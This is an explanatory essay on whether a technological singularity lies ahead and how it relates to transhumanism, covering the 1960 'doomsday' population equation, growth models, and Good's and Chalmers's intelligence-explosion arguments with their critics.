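# Whether a technological singularity lies ahead, and how far it lies from transhumanism

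## What a technological singularity and transhumanism are

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which accelerating technology changes human life so fundamentally and quickly that past experience is no longer a guide to what comes next. Transhumanism is the view, and the movement around it, that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, disease and limited intelligence. Many of the same writers have taken up both ideas, but a singularity is an event that can be forecast, while transhumanism is mostly a position about what is worth wanting and working for. A person can be a transhumanist without expecting a singularity.

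### From a mathematical term to a historical one

Mathematicians use "singularity" for a point where a function stops behaving normally. A simple example is 1/x, which equals 1 at x = 1, 10 at x = 0.1, and 1,000 at x = 0.001, but has no value at x = 0.

The use of "singularity" for human history goes back to a sentence in a memoir of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped found game theory and modern computing. His friend Stanislaw Ulam, also a mathematician, wrote the memoir for the American Mathematical Society after von Neumann died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race". After that point, life could not go on in its familiar form.

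Ulam reported nothing more of the conversation, and his account is weak evidence for anything. He gave no date for the talk and did not make clear whether he or von Neumann used the phrase. The philosopher Max More, in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, dates it to 1958, when von Neumann was already dead. Ulam (1957) told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that he had written his first draft in haste to meet a deadline, although he still had time to change it. Von Neumann was also not a reliable forecaster. Ulam remembered his forecasts of the events leading to the Second World War as amazingly correct, but von Neumann also thought another calamity extremely likely almost immediately after the war, and none came.

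In complex analysis, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so no trend can be extended through it. The two mathematicians would have known this meaning, but nothing in the memoir shows that they had it in mind. The sentence also doesn't mention intelligent machines or improved humans, which most people now associate with the word.

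### Three senses of the word

By the 2000s, "singularity" had several meanings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of artificial intelligence (AI), sorted them into three schools in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). For each school, he described a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

| Sense | Core claim | Strong claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up and the recent past understates how much is coming | Progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely |
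| Prediction horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future after that will differ in kind from the past | Only an equally intelligent mind could foresee what such a mind would do, so nobody can predict what follows |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds are better at making minds smarter, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges far past the human level before it hits physical limits |

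Yudkowsky called the prediction horizon the "Event Horizon" and credited the idea to Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist whose 1993 essay did much to popularize the term "singularity". The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that machines would design better machines. Ulam's sentence fits neither school exactly, because it links accelerating change to a break in human affairs and doesn't mention prediction.

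Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. Suppose a forecaster uses Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, to predict what the world will be like in 2099. If smarter-than-human AI arrives before then, the forecaster is predicting what those minds will do, which is impossible according to the strong prediction-horizon claim. The forecaster also assumes that progress will keep its old pace even after the researchers run at the speed of transistors, which the strong explosion claim denies.

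Even the weaker versions can occur separately. If human researchers kept technology improving at a steadily rising pace for a century, using machines that never became good at designing their successors, change would accelerate without an explosion, and forecasts would hold up reasonably well. Alternatively, one laboratory might build, at enormous cost, a single mind far beyond any human, and neither the laboratory nor the mind might find a way to improve it. People would then face a prediction horizon because they could not foresee the mind's ideas, but no runaway process would have caused it. Technology could also stagnate for fifty years until somebody built a machine that could improve itself and whose goal its builders knew exactly. Intelligence would then explode without a long acceleration beforehand, and people could foresee the outcome in outline, though not the steps.

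The essay's own chess example shows why I would separate foreseeing steps from foreseeing outcomes.

Predicting each move of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, would require playing at its level, but a spectator who cannot guess a single move can still bet sensibly on who will win. The strong prediction-horizon claim therefore does not follow from the premise that the new minds are smarter alone. In the *Transhumanist FAQ*, a statement of the movement's views, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) made the related point that unpredictability is logically distinct from abruptness and must be argued for separately.

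### Exponential growth and finite-time blow-up

Much of the argument about singularities turns on the difference between two kinds of growth. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that economists often use:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is whatever is growing (a population, an economy, the ability of an AI system), dA/dt is the speed at which it grows, and k is a constant. The exponent r sets how strongly the current level of A feeds back into the speed. With r = 0, there is no feedback and A grows at a constant speed. With r = 1, the speed is proportional to A, so growth is exponential. With r above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed.

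Suppose A starts at 1, k is 0.1 and time runs in years. Both versions below then start out growing at 10% a year.

| Year | A when r = 1 | A when r = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.72 | no value |

When r = 1, the growth rate stays at 10% and every doubling takes about 6.9 years. A eventually becomes huge but is finite on every date. When r = 2, the growth rate rises with A, reaching 20% a year when A is 2 and 100% a year when A is 10. The first doubling takes 5 years, the next 2.5 and the next 1.25, so infinitely many doublings fit into the first ten years, which is called finite-time blow-up. Blow-up also happens when r is much closer to 1. With the same starting numbers, it comes in year 100 if r = 1.1 and in year 1,000 if r = 1.01, so a small error in estimating r can move the date by centuries.

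Nothing real becomes infinite in year 10. The formula for r = 2 is A = 1/(1 − 0.1t), which gives −10 for year 11, a meaningless value for a population or an economy. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes in the infinity. Physicists take a singularity in a model as a sign of where the model must break down, and Ord suggests reading these growth models the same way. On this reading, something the equation omits has to take over before the blow-up date. Ordinary exponential growth has the same limitation. Animals in a new habitat multiply exponentially until crowding slows them, so the full curve is S-shaped.

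A blow-up formula may still be useful. It could describe a short stretch of time very well, and A might rise a thousandfold or a millionfold before the formula fails. The important quantity for a forecast is how high A gets by then, which can't be worked out from the blow-up date alone.

Sometimes the infinity comes only from the choice of measure, which physicists call a coordinate singularity. Ord's example is a machine's average time between failures, which grows toward infinity as the machine approaches perfect reliability, while the share of tasks it gets right only rises to 100%.

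### Generation time

The equation treats feedback as continuous, but real feedback happens in rounds. When a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the howl builds up in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to travel back to the microphone. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. Here it is the time from one improved machine to the next, or from one improved person to the next.

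The time each round of improvement takes matters more than the size of the improvement. If every round takes a year, only ten rounds fit into ten years, and ten finite improvements add up to a finite total, however large each one is. Growth can become infinite by a fixed date only if infinitely many rounds happen before it, so the rounds must shrink towards zero quickly enough to keep their total time finite. In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, gave a simple example in which computers do the research that doubles computer speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the computers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and the whole infinite series takes four years.

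Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, because building a chip factory or training a model takes some minimum time. If generation times stop shrinking while each round still multiplies A by the same factor, growth speeds up for a while and then settles into a faster exponential, until some other limit flattens it. This could change human life enormously without a mathematical singularity. Rising growth rates are therefore weaker evidence of a singularity than they seem. If a quantity grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continues, it will outgrow any exponential but never become infinite in a finite time.

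### Transhumanism

The word "transhumanism" reached print in its modern sense in 1957, at about the same time as Ulam's memoir, when the British biologist Julian Huxley published an essay under that title. The essay, later reprinted in a journal (Huxley, 2015), defined the belief as "man remaining man, but transcending himself" by realising new possibilities of human nature. Huxley thought that once enough people sincerely held this belief, humanity would be on the edge of an existence as different from ours as ours is from Peking Man's. The means he proposed were education, a better social environment, population policy and techniques of spiritual development, and accelerating machines play no part in the essay.

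The present transhumanist movement did not grow out of Huxley's; according to More, Huxley's use of the word "transhumanism" came to light only years after others had coined it independently. More's own 1990 essay defined transhumanism as a philosophy that seeks "the continuation and acceleration of the evolution of intelligent life" beyond its human form and limits through science and technology. Only the word "acceleration" in that definition suggests a singularity, and More did not insist on it. When a correspondent on a mailing list objected that people could pass their present limits without any acceleration, More (1998) agreed and called the word one of the definition's imperfections. In another definition, in *Defining "transhumanism", a new suggestion*, he allowed "the next couple of centuries" for going beyond human limits.

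What replaced Huxley's "man remaining man" was a willingness to change human nature itself. Most political thinking and futurology, Bostrom (1998), in *What is Transhumanism?*, observed, assumes that the human condition is at root constant, and transhumanists reject the assumption. Their aims fall under a few headings:

- a longer healthy life, and for many transhumanists an end to ageing
- higher intelligence, including better memory and reasoning
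- control over one's own moods, desires and emotional range
- control over the body, from resistance to disease to a free choice of form

Transhumanists would call someone who went far enough along any of these lines a posthuman. *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008) defines the term fairly exactly, as a being with at least one general capacity (for healthy life, for thought or for emotion) that greatly exceeds the maximum any current human could reach without new technology. A woman of 170 with the health of a 30-year-old and ordinary intelligence would qualify, even if her society had not gone through a singularity.

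The *Transhumanist FAQ* extends "posthuman" to wholly artificial intelligences. By that definition, any superintelligence, meaning a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every field, is posthuman, and its arrival looks like a transhumanist success even if no person has changed. Keeping "posthuman" for beings descended or made from humans avoids settling by definition whether it would be such a success.

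Transhumanists disagree about whether to expect a singularity. According to More, some in the movement expect one, while others expect technology to advance at different rates in different fields and periods. He holds that no specific prediction is essential to transhumanism, which commits its followers to goals but not to means or schedules.

### Where enhancement may stand

Anyone weighing a forecast, an argument or a technology in this area has two things to settle. Does it give good reason to expect a threshold, and in which sense? And where does human enhancement, the raising of a person's abilities or lifespan above the normal human range, stand relative to that threshold? There are four possible answers to the question about enhancement:

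- It is a route to the threshold. Yudkowsky's essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has an example: people with computer links in their brains use their added intelligence to design better links.
- It is a result. Machines become superintelligent first, and their research then yields the cure for ageing or the brain implant.
- It is the same event. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast that humans merge with machines by 2045 is the best-known version.
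- It is unrelated. A drug that added thirty healthy years would delight transhumanists in a world where technology otherwise kept its usual pace, and machines could go on improving machines while human bodies and brains stayed as they are.

Whether human enhancement leads to a singularity or results from one depends largely on timing. A child with enhanced intelligence needs about two decades to grow up and start work on the next enhancement, whereas a new AI system can follow the last one within months. If enhanced people and AI systems are both developing their own successors, the AI systems will probably reach a singularity first. Enhancement could still lead to a singularity without repeated rounds if a single generation of enhanced researchers built the machine that others could not. The answer can also depend on which meaning of "singularity" is used, since longer careers for scientists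 might contribute slightly to accelerating change without bringing an intelligence explosion any closer.

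## The 1960 population equation that pointed to November 2026

In November 1960, the journal *Science* published *Doomsday* (Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), which forecast that the number of people on Earth would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot worked in the same department. Their singularity was one of accelerating change, in this case population growth, and did not involve intelligent machines.

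### From cooperation to a hyperbola

If each person in a population of *N* adds an average of *a* people per year (births minus deaths), the population changes at the rate *dN/dt = aN*. If *a* is constant, growth is exponential. Biologists usually let *a* fall as *N* rises, to allow for crowding. The resulting S-shaped curve fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well.

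Von Foerster and colleagues argued that humans might behave in the opposite way. Animals that can't communicate play a competitive game against one another. People can talk, so they form coalitions, and in the limit the whole population acts as a single player against nature. A larger coalition may be better at removing dangers and raising living standards, so the growth rate could rise with numbers. They expressed this as

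a = a₀N^(1/k)

where a₀ and k are constants to estimate from data. Substituting it into the first equation gives

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

This is Ord's growth equation with r = 1 + 1/k. For any positive k, r is above 1, so the blow-up follows from the premise before anyone has looked at a single population figure. The data only settle when it happens. Dividing both sides by N^(1 + 1/k) and integrating gives

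N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

Here t is the year, K is a constant that combines a₀ and k, and t₀, which the authors called "doomsday", is the year when the denominator reaches zero.

### The fit and the birthday

To find the constants, they collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and dropped any they suspected of merely repeating another. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

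with a typical error of about 7%. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the formula amounts to dividing 179 billion by the number of years left. Halving the years left doubles the population, so each doubling takes about half of the remaining time. The authors had proposed only a "weak" dependence of growth on numbers, but the fit gave a strong one: twice as many people meant a growth rate about twice as high.

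The margin on the date was 5.5 years either way, so the fit pointed to some time between 2021 and 2032. The fraction 0.87 falls in mid-November, but the exact day was a joke. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who explained that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

Alongside the joke, the paper made a serious claim that its forecast was stable. It calculated that, with the population figures available in their own times, Charlemagne could have used the equation to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. That is better than a forecast that moves later whenever the figures are updated. But estimates of ancient populations are rough, and a good fit supports the shape of the curve without showing that cooperation produced it. The equation also fails badly for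 the distant past. It puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, although astronomers in 1960 thought the universe was 24 billion years old. The paper treated this as part of the fun, but it shows that the equation could hold only over a limited range.

### The forecast against the real population

The table compares the formula's values, calculated for the start of each year, with the real population. The population figures up to 1990 come from the historical table in economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). The last two are rounder figures, 6 billion from DeLong (1998) and 8 billion in 2022 from *News just in* (Hart, 2026).

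| Year | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
| 2000 | 6.88 | a little over 6 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | a little under 8 |

For thirty years, the supposedly absurd formula underestimated the world's population. *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, one of the follow-up articles Umpleby lists in *Papers on World Population*, appeared in *Science* in 1987. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to lose accuracy only around 1993.

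I think this overstates how well the equation did, because the growth rate had departed from the formula much earlier. In the 1960s the real population grew by 2.0% a year, while the formula implied 1.6%. In the 1970s both figures were 1.9%. In the 1980s real growth slipped to 1.8%, while the formula implied a rise to 2.4%. Fast growth in the 1960s had put the population ahead of the formula, and the slowdown didn't erase that lead until the 1990s, so the failure showed up in the head count about two decades later than in the growth rate.

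The forecast fails even allowing for its margin of error. If doomsday moves to 2032, the late end of the range, and the other constants stay the same, the formula gives 14.8 billion people for 2020.

### What broke the loop

People began to have fewer children. Around 1960, by Hart's figures, women had five children on average and there were 32 births a year for every thousand people. Those figures are now 2.2 and 16. The population doubled from 2 to 4 billion between 1926 and 1974 and doubled again by 2022. Both doublings took 48 years, but under the formula the second should have taken about 23.

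Population growth slowed while food supplies were still increasing. Thomas Malthus, the English economist, had argued around 1800 that population would outrun its food. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", the 1960 paper, predicted that technology would keep preventing this, as it mostly has. Its best-known line warned that our great-great-grandchildren would not die of hunger but would "be squeezed to death". The paper wrongly assumed that better living conditions would keep leading to more children.

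If this had not stopped the hyperbola, something else would have. Shendruk (2026) calculated in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that by the end of 2025 the formula had the population doubling every six months, which is shorter than a pregnancy. In Ord's terms, the generation time of this loop has a hard minimum, because a baby takes nine months to arrive and many more years to become a parent, however good the technology is.

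### When the date passed

World population was about 8.3 billion in the autumn of 2026, and DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, noted that demographers in dozens of countries now worry about falling birth rates instead. Hart, a mathematician asked by the BBC for comment, congratulated humanity on slowing to "merely exponential growth". The programme of the Complexity Science Hub's *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference* in Vienna included the coming population peak and the mathematics of singularities.

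*Science* marked the occasion with a retrospective by Javier Birchenall, *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, wrote that Birchenall recalled the paper's modelling innovation, early successes and eventual failure. Rocha, whose early career von Foerster had supported, objected that the retrospective missed the irony. Rocha argued that von Foerster never believed in the doomsday and expected society to develop some way to limit its population. On this reading, the larger lesson was that nobody can predict an adaptive system by extrapolating from its past.

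Cohen took nearly the opposite view in the interview with Gibbs, saying that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. The paper partly supports both views. Its subtitle makes the forecast conditional on past growth continuing, and its last section calls for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the population at a chosen level. Von Foerster and his co-authors calculated that this would mean cutting the birth rate to about half and the average family to just over two children, which is close to what happened. But they thought such a mechanism would be "extraordinarily difficult" to establish, and the measures they listed included legislation and heavy taxes on larger families. They were urging population control, not predicting it, and their equation has no term for how many children couples want.

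One reader saw this gap at once. *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern, 2026) describes a letter in von Foerster's papers that a woman in Nova Scotia sent in November 1960. Pregnant again in middle age, she wrote that the population problem would soon be under control if women could have only the children they wanted. Von Foerster replied that he agreed wholeheartedly. The same archive gives some support to Rocha's view of the paper as a performance. Von Foerster had trained as a magician, and an early draft said humanity would choke to death, which was later changed to being squeezed to death.

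### People as the source of ideas

Von Foerster's premise did not specify how a larger population makes life easier. Kremer proposed that more people have more ideas. Inventing something takes the same effort however many people use it, so if each person has a fixed chance of inventing something, a larger population improves its technology faster. In his simplest model, technology grows at the rate gp, where p is population and g is research productivity per person.

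The other half of the loop comes from Malthus. Better technology lets the land feed more people, and the population grows until income per head falls back to subsistence. The size of the increase depends on land's share of output. If that share is about a third, which Kremer considered a generous estimate, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. Together, the two halves make the population's growth rate proportional to its size, so r is 2, almost exactly the value from the 1960 fit.

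Kremer's figures, which go back to one million BC, roughly follow this pattern. Between 1750 and 1960, population rose 4.2-fold and its growth rate 4.5-fold. The match is looser over longer periods, with centuries of no growth or decline around the Mongol invasions and the Black Death. Kremer also compared societies that had no technological contact with one another, and found that those with larger populations at the start went on to have faster technological change and faster population growth. This comparison is better evidence because it can separate the effect of population from the effect of time, whereas both increase together in the worldwide figures.

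The simple model has the same flaw as the 1960 equation because its population growth never slows. Kremer fixed this by dropping the assumption that population adjusts instantly. If technology improves faster than people can multiply, income per head rises above subsistence. People in richer societies have fewer children, so population growth stops accelerating.

He also considered whether ideas might get harder to find. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology, each new one contributes a smaller percentage. The growth rate of population is then proportional to about the two-thirds power of population, which makes r about 1.67. That is still above 1, so the Malthusian loop would still blow up.

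### Roodman's spread of dates

The same mathematics applies to economic output. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) fitted a growth model to many millennia of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. Because his model includes chance, it yields a probability distribution of dates, whereas von Foerster's yielded one date with a margin. In the fitted model, an explosion is "essentially inevitable", and the median year is 2047. *Some thoughts on David Roodman’s model of economic growth*, an essay by one of his colleagues, adds that the distribution implies a 50% chance that the world economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043.

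Roodman did not present 2047 as a reliable forecast. He called the model's near-certainty of an explosion implausible and noted that the model has trouble reproducing the stable growth of recent decades. When he let the economy use up natural resources, the infinities disappeared, and an explosion could lead to a collapse. He concluded that the world economy tends towards instability over the long run and that the range of credible futures is wide. This seems right to me. The 2047 date relies on thousands of years of acceleration, though the most recent decades show none, so it has the same weakness as the 2026 date from the 1960 equation. The spread around the date covers only errors that the model allows for.

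### Whether AI could restore the loop

In his 2019 Slate Star Codex post *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled*, Scott Alexander tried to explain why the acceleration stopped. For most of history, the time the world economy took to double kept shrinking, on a trend that pointed to infinite growth in the early 21st century. Around 1960 the doubling time stopped shrinking. Alexander, who credited most of the good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, attributed this to population. More money used to mean more food, more people and so more inventors. Once richer people stopped having more children, money no longer produced inventors at anything like the old rate. Alexander wrote that "tractors can't invent things", so machines made up for some of the missing labour but not for the missing inventors.

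(Alexander credits von Foerster with the idea that each person has some chance of making a discovery. That step is Kremer's; the 1960 paper relied on cooperation.)

AI could repair the broken link if it can do research. Money would buy computers, the computers would run more AI researchers, and their discoveries would produce more money. Each AI researcher need not be much smarter than a person, because the loop depends on how many there are. This argument for accelerating change can therefore hold without an intelligence explosion. Pregnancy and childhood also don't limit how fast AI researchers can multiply, although Alexander expected some other bottleneck to appear eventually.

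A return to the hyperbola depends largely on whether AI replaces researchers or only assists them. When a reader suggested that AI would make human researchers more productive long before it did research itself, Alexander agreed but doubted that this would be enough. If one AI system doubles a scientist's progress, a second one won't triple it. Assistance gives research a one-time speedup, after which the number of scientists limits its pace again. For the hyperbola to return, research has to keep growing with the money spent on it. One place to look for this is the AI companies' own research in 2025 and 2026.

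*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) supports the historical half of the argument. Income per head in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, while world output accelerated over ten thousand years. Davidson found that growth theory, combined with the fall in birth rates, can explain both facts. But Alexander labelled his post "very speculative" and admitted that parts of it rest on eyeballing heavily transformed graphs. The economist Robin Hanson reads the same history as a few separate periods of exponential growth. If he is right, there was no single hyperbolic trend for AI to restore.

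The 1960 equation gives no good reason to expect a threshold now. Its successors suggest that growth could accelerate again if AI systems can do the work of inventors and if research keeps increasing in proportion to spending. Two thousand years of data can't show whether either condition holds, because people did all the inventing in that period.

### Enhancement and the head count

Human enhancement is unrelated to this threshold. The equation describes the number of people, not their traits, so the population could have grown to infinity even if everyone had stayed as mortal and as clever as people were in 1960. Enhanced intelligence would raise g in Kremer's model. If everyone became twice as inventive, technology would improve twice as fast at any given population, but that single gain would not restore the link between wealth and the number of inventors.

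Longer life, the oldest transhumanist aim, affects population size only modestly. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that a population stays constant when its yearly birth rate equals one divided by the average lifespan. If lifespans doubled from 70 to 140 years, keeping the population constant would require halving the birth rate, from about 14 births per thousand people to about 7. The world's birth rate has roughly halved since 1960.

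## Good's 1965 argument that machines would design better machines

The feedback loop in the 1960 population equation depended on people having children, and it broke when they chose to have smaller families. The British statistician I. J. Good had already described a loop that depended on machines instead. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once a machine was good enough, people could set it to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. The better-known version of the argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), and it concerns a singularity in the sense of an intelligence explosion.

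### The argument and the forecast

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The rest follows quickly:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any person could.
3. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

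The third step assumes that the process repeats. Ord notes that Good left this implicit. The philosopher David Chalmers filled in the reasoning in *The Singularity* (2010). If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is a better designer than they are, then it can design a machine better than itself. Its successor can do the same.

Good's argument has a gap because his definition compares the machine with one man, whereas a large team might need decades and a whole industry to build the first ultraintelligent machine. A machine cleverer than any member of that team would not necessarily outdo the team as a whole. Thousands of copies might, if the hardware were cheap enough, but Good guessed that simulating all the neurons of a single brain would cost about a hundred billion dollars.

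Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Chalmers quotes the passage only up to this condition, while Vinge's 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes it in full.

Good's contemporary B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that nobody needed a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains by having children. Good agreed that a merely human-level machine would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that a machine costing twice as much would be ultraintelligent. He gave no calculation for this guess, and much of his argument depends on it, because the intelligence explosion starts only after somebody has built a machine with superhuman ability.

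Good also made a forecast: it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did. The failure shows that he underestimated the difficulty of the first machine, but it doesn't test what would happen after one existed. His description of the machine has aged better than his date. He expected a very large artificial neural network with high linguistic ability, which would learn partly from positive and negative reinforcement. (He also suggested connecting the artificial neurons by tiny radio transmitters.)

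### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers divided the argument into premises so that opponents would have to say which one they rejected. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. AI++ is what most writers call superintelligence. The argument then runs:

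1. There will be AI before long.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Every line includes the qualification "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything, such as a war or a ban, that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems.

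For the first premise, Chalmers argued that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so people working with foresight should be able to produce it too. The second premise depends on how people create AI. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't produce geniuses. By contrast, the designers of a learning algorithm can usually improve it or train it for longer.

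The third premise is Good's argument, and it relies on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis: a given gain in intelligence yields at least as large a gain in the ability to design intelligence. He also stated it formally. Let G(x) be a system's score on some ability, and let G′(x) be the highest score of any system that x can create. The thesis requires that people can create something with a higher score than their own and that, whenever a has a higher score than b,

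G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b)

Suppose people score 100 and the best machine they can build scores 110. The machine is 10% better than they are, so its best creation must be at least 10% better than theirs, scoring at least 121. The next machine scores at least 133, and so on. The table compares this with two other series that also begin with a 10% gain.

| Round | Gain halves each time | Gain stays at 10% | Gain doubles each time |
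| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 116 | 121 | 132 |
| 3 | 118 | 133 | 185 |
| 5 | 121 | 161 | 865 |
| 10 | 121 | 259 | 515 million |

Chalmers gave the halving series as an example of how the thesis could fail. The loop keeps running, but the score never reaches 122. With a constant 10% gain, it takes 49 rounds to reach a hundred times the human score, which Chalmers suggested as one possible mark of superintelligence. If the gain doubles each round, it takes seven rounds.

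Gains that shrink slowly can still add up to a large increase. If each gain is 99% of the one before (10%, then 9.9%, then 9.8%), the score passes a hundred times the human level in 65 rounds and levels off at about 17,000 times. The conclusion therefore doesn't need the full proportionality thesis, and Chalmers allowed for weaker versions that hold only for a limited number of rounds. The size of the increase depends on how fast the gains shrink, and the dates depend on how long each round takes, which is Ord's generation time.

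Chalmers thought the proportionality thesis was perhaps the most promising place to attack the argument. His paper drew 26 commentaries in a journal symposium, and he wrote in his reply that he was mildly disappointed that none of them focused on the thesis.

Good's own evidence for this argument was thin. He pointed out that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad made two convincing objections. The example comes from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that large returns would last through many rounds of improvement. It also confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been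 more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and it isn't clear that Turing's machines could design anything.

### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad argues against a strong version of the hypothesis, in which machine intelligence grows at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above the human level. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and he mentions the 1960 population equation as a warning against extending a curve. He also makes arguments that don't depend on the burden of proof.

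In one argument, Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. The best-known evidence, which he cites, comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law held during those years only because companies kept putting more people and money into research. At that rate, the research effort needed for each doubling of chip density itself doubled about once a decade.

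Other fields show the same pattern. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

Thorstad argues that machines would also face falling research productivity, since the difficulty lies in the problem and not in the researcher. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether Good's loop would die out. A given amount of research would achieve less and less, but the loop would also increase the amount of research with every round.

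At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip grew about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the research effort needed to sustain that pace grew eighteen-fold. If programs running on those chips had done the research, and a chip with twice as many transistors could do twice as much of it, the same number of chips would have supplied three million times as much research by 2014, far more than the eighteen-fold increase required. The evidence that ideas get harder to find would then be compatible with an intelligence explosion. The calculation assumes that research capacity grows in proportion to the number of transistors and that nothing else slows the work, and Thorstad disputes both assumptions.

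The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, answered such criticisms in *Rebooting the singularity*, published in July 2025. They separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much less vulnerable to the objections. They also defend the strong version, using evidence on progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when strong growth can occur.

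When Kirk-Giannini presented the paper on an online forum, one commenter objected to its default assumption that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to effective computing power. The commenter wrote that two copies of one system are not like two people with different training and ideas. Kirk-Giannini asked readers to imagine copying Ava, a talented engineer at a leading laboratory. Her copies would start out with identical ideas but could retrain, whereas a laboratory that kept hiring people would have to accept less able ones. The commenter accepted this for a few copies, but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots.

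I find the commenter's point stronger for large numbers, which the chip calculation relies on. Having more researchers is also different from having better ones. Ord notes that economic models of the loop often measure how efficiently AI does research at a human level, so they describe an explosion of labour rather than intelligence. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes both efficiency and capability in one model, where an explosion requires the returns to each to exceed 1. Whether real AI research meets such conditions has to be measured, and economists have begun to estimate the returns.

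### Bottlenecks and physical limits

A process can go no faster than its slowest part allows. Suppose each new machine takes ten months, nine for design and one for manufacture. Even if better designers cut the design time to nothing, each machine would still take a month, so the whole process would be only ten times faster. Thorstad takes this argument from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues and applies it to mining, power supply and chip factories, none of which is likely to become thousands of times faster overnight.

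Bottlenecks are a good reason to doubt an explosion that takes days or hours, but a weaker objection to Chalmers, who allowed decades for each step. Even if bottlenecks meant that each round took at least a month, 49 rounds with a 10% gain each could reach a hundred times the human level in about four years. To stop the loop, bottlenecks would also have to reduce the gain from each round.

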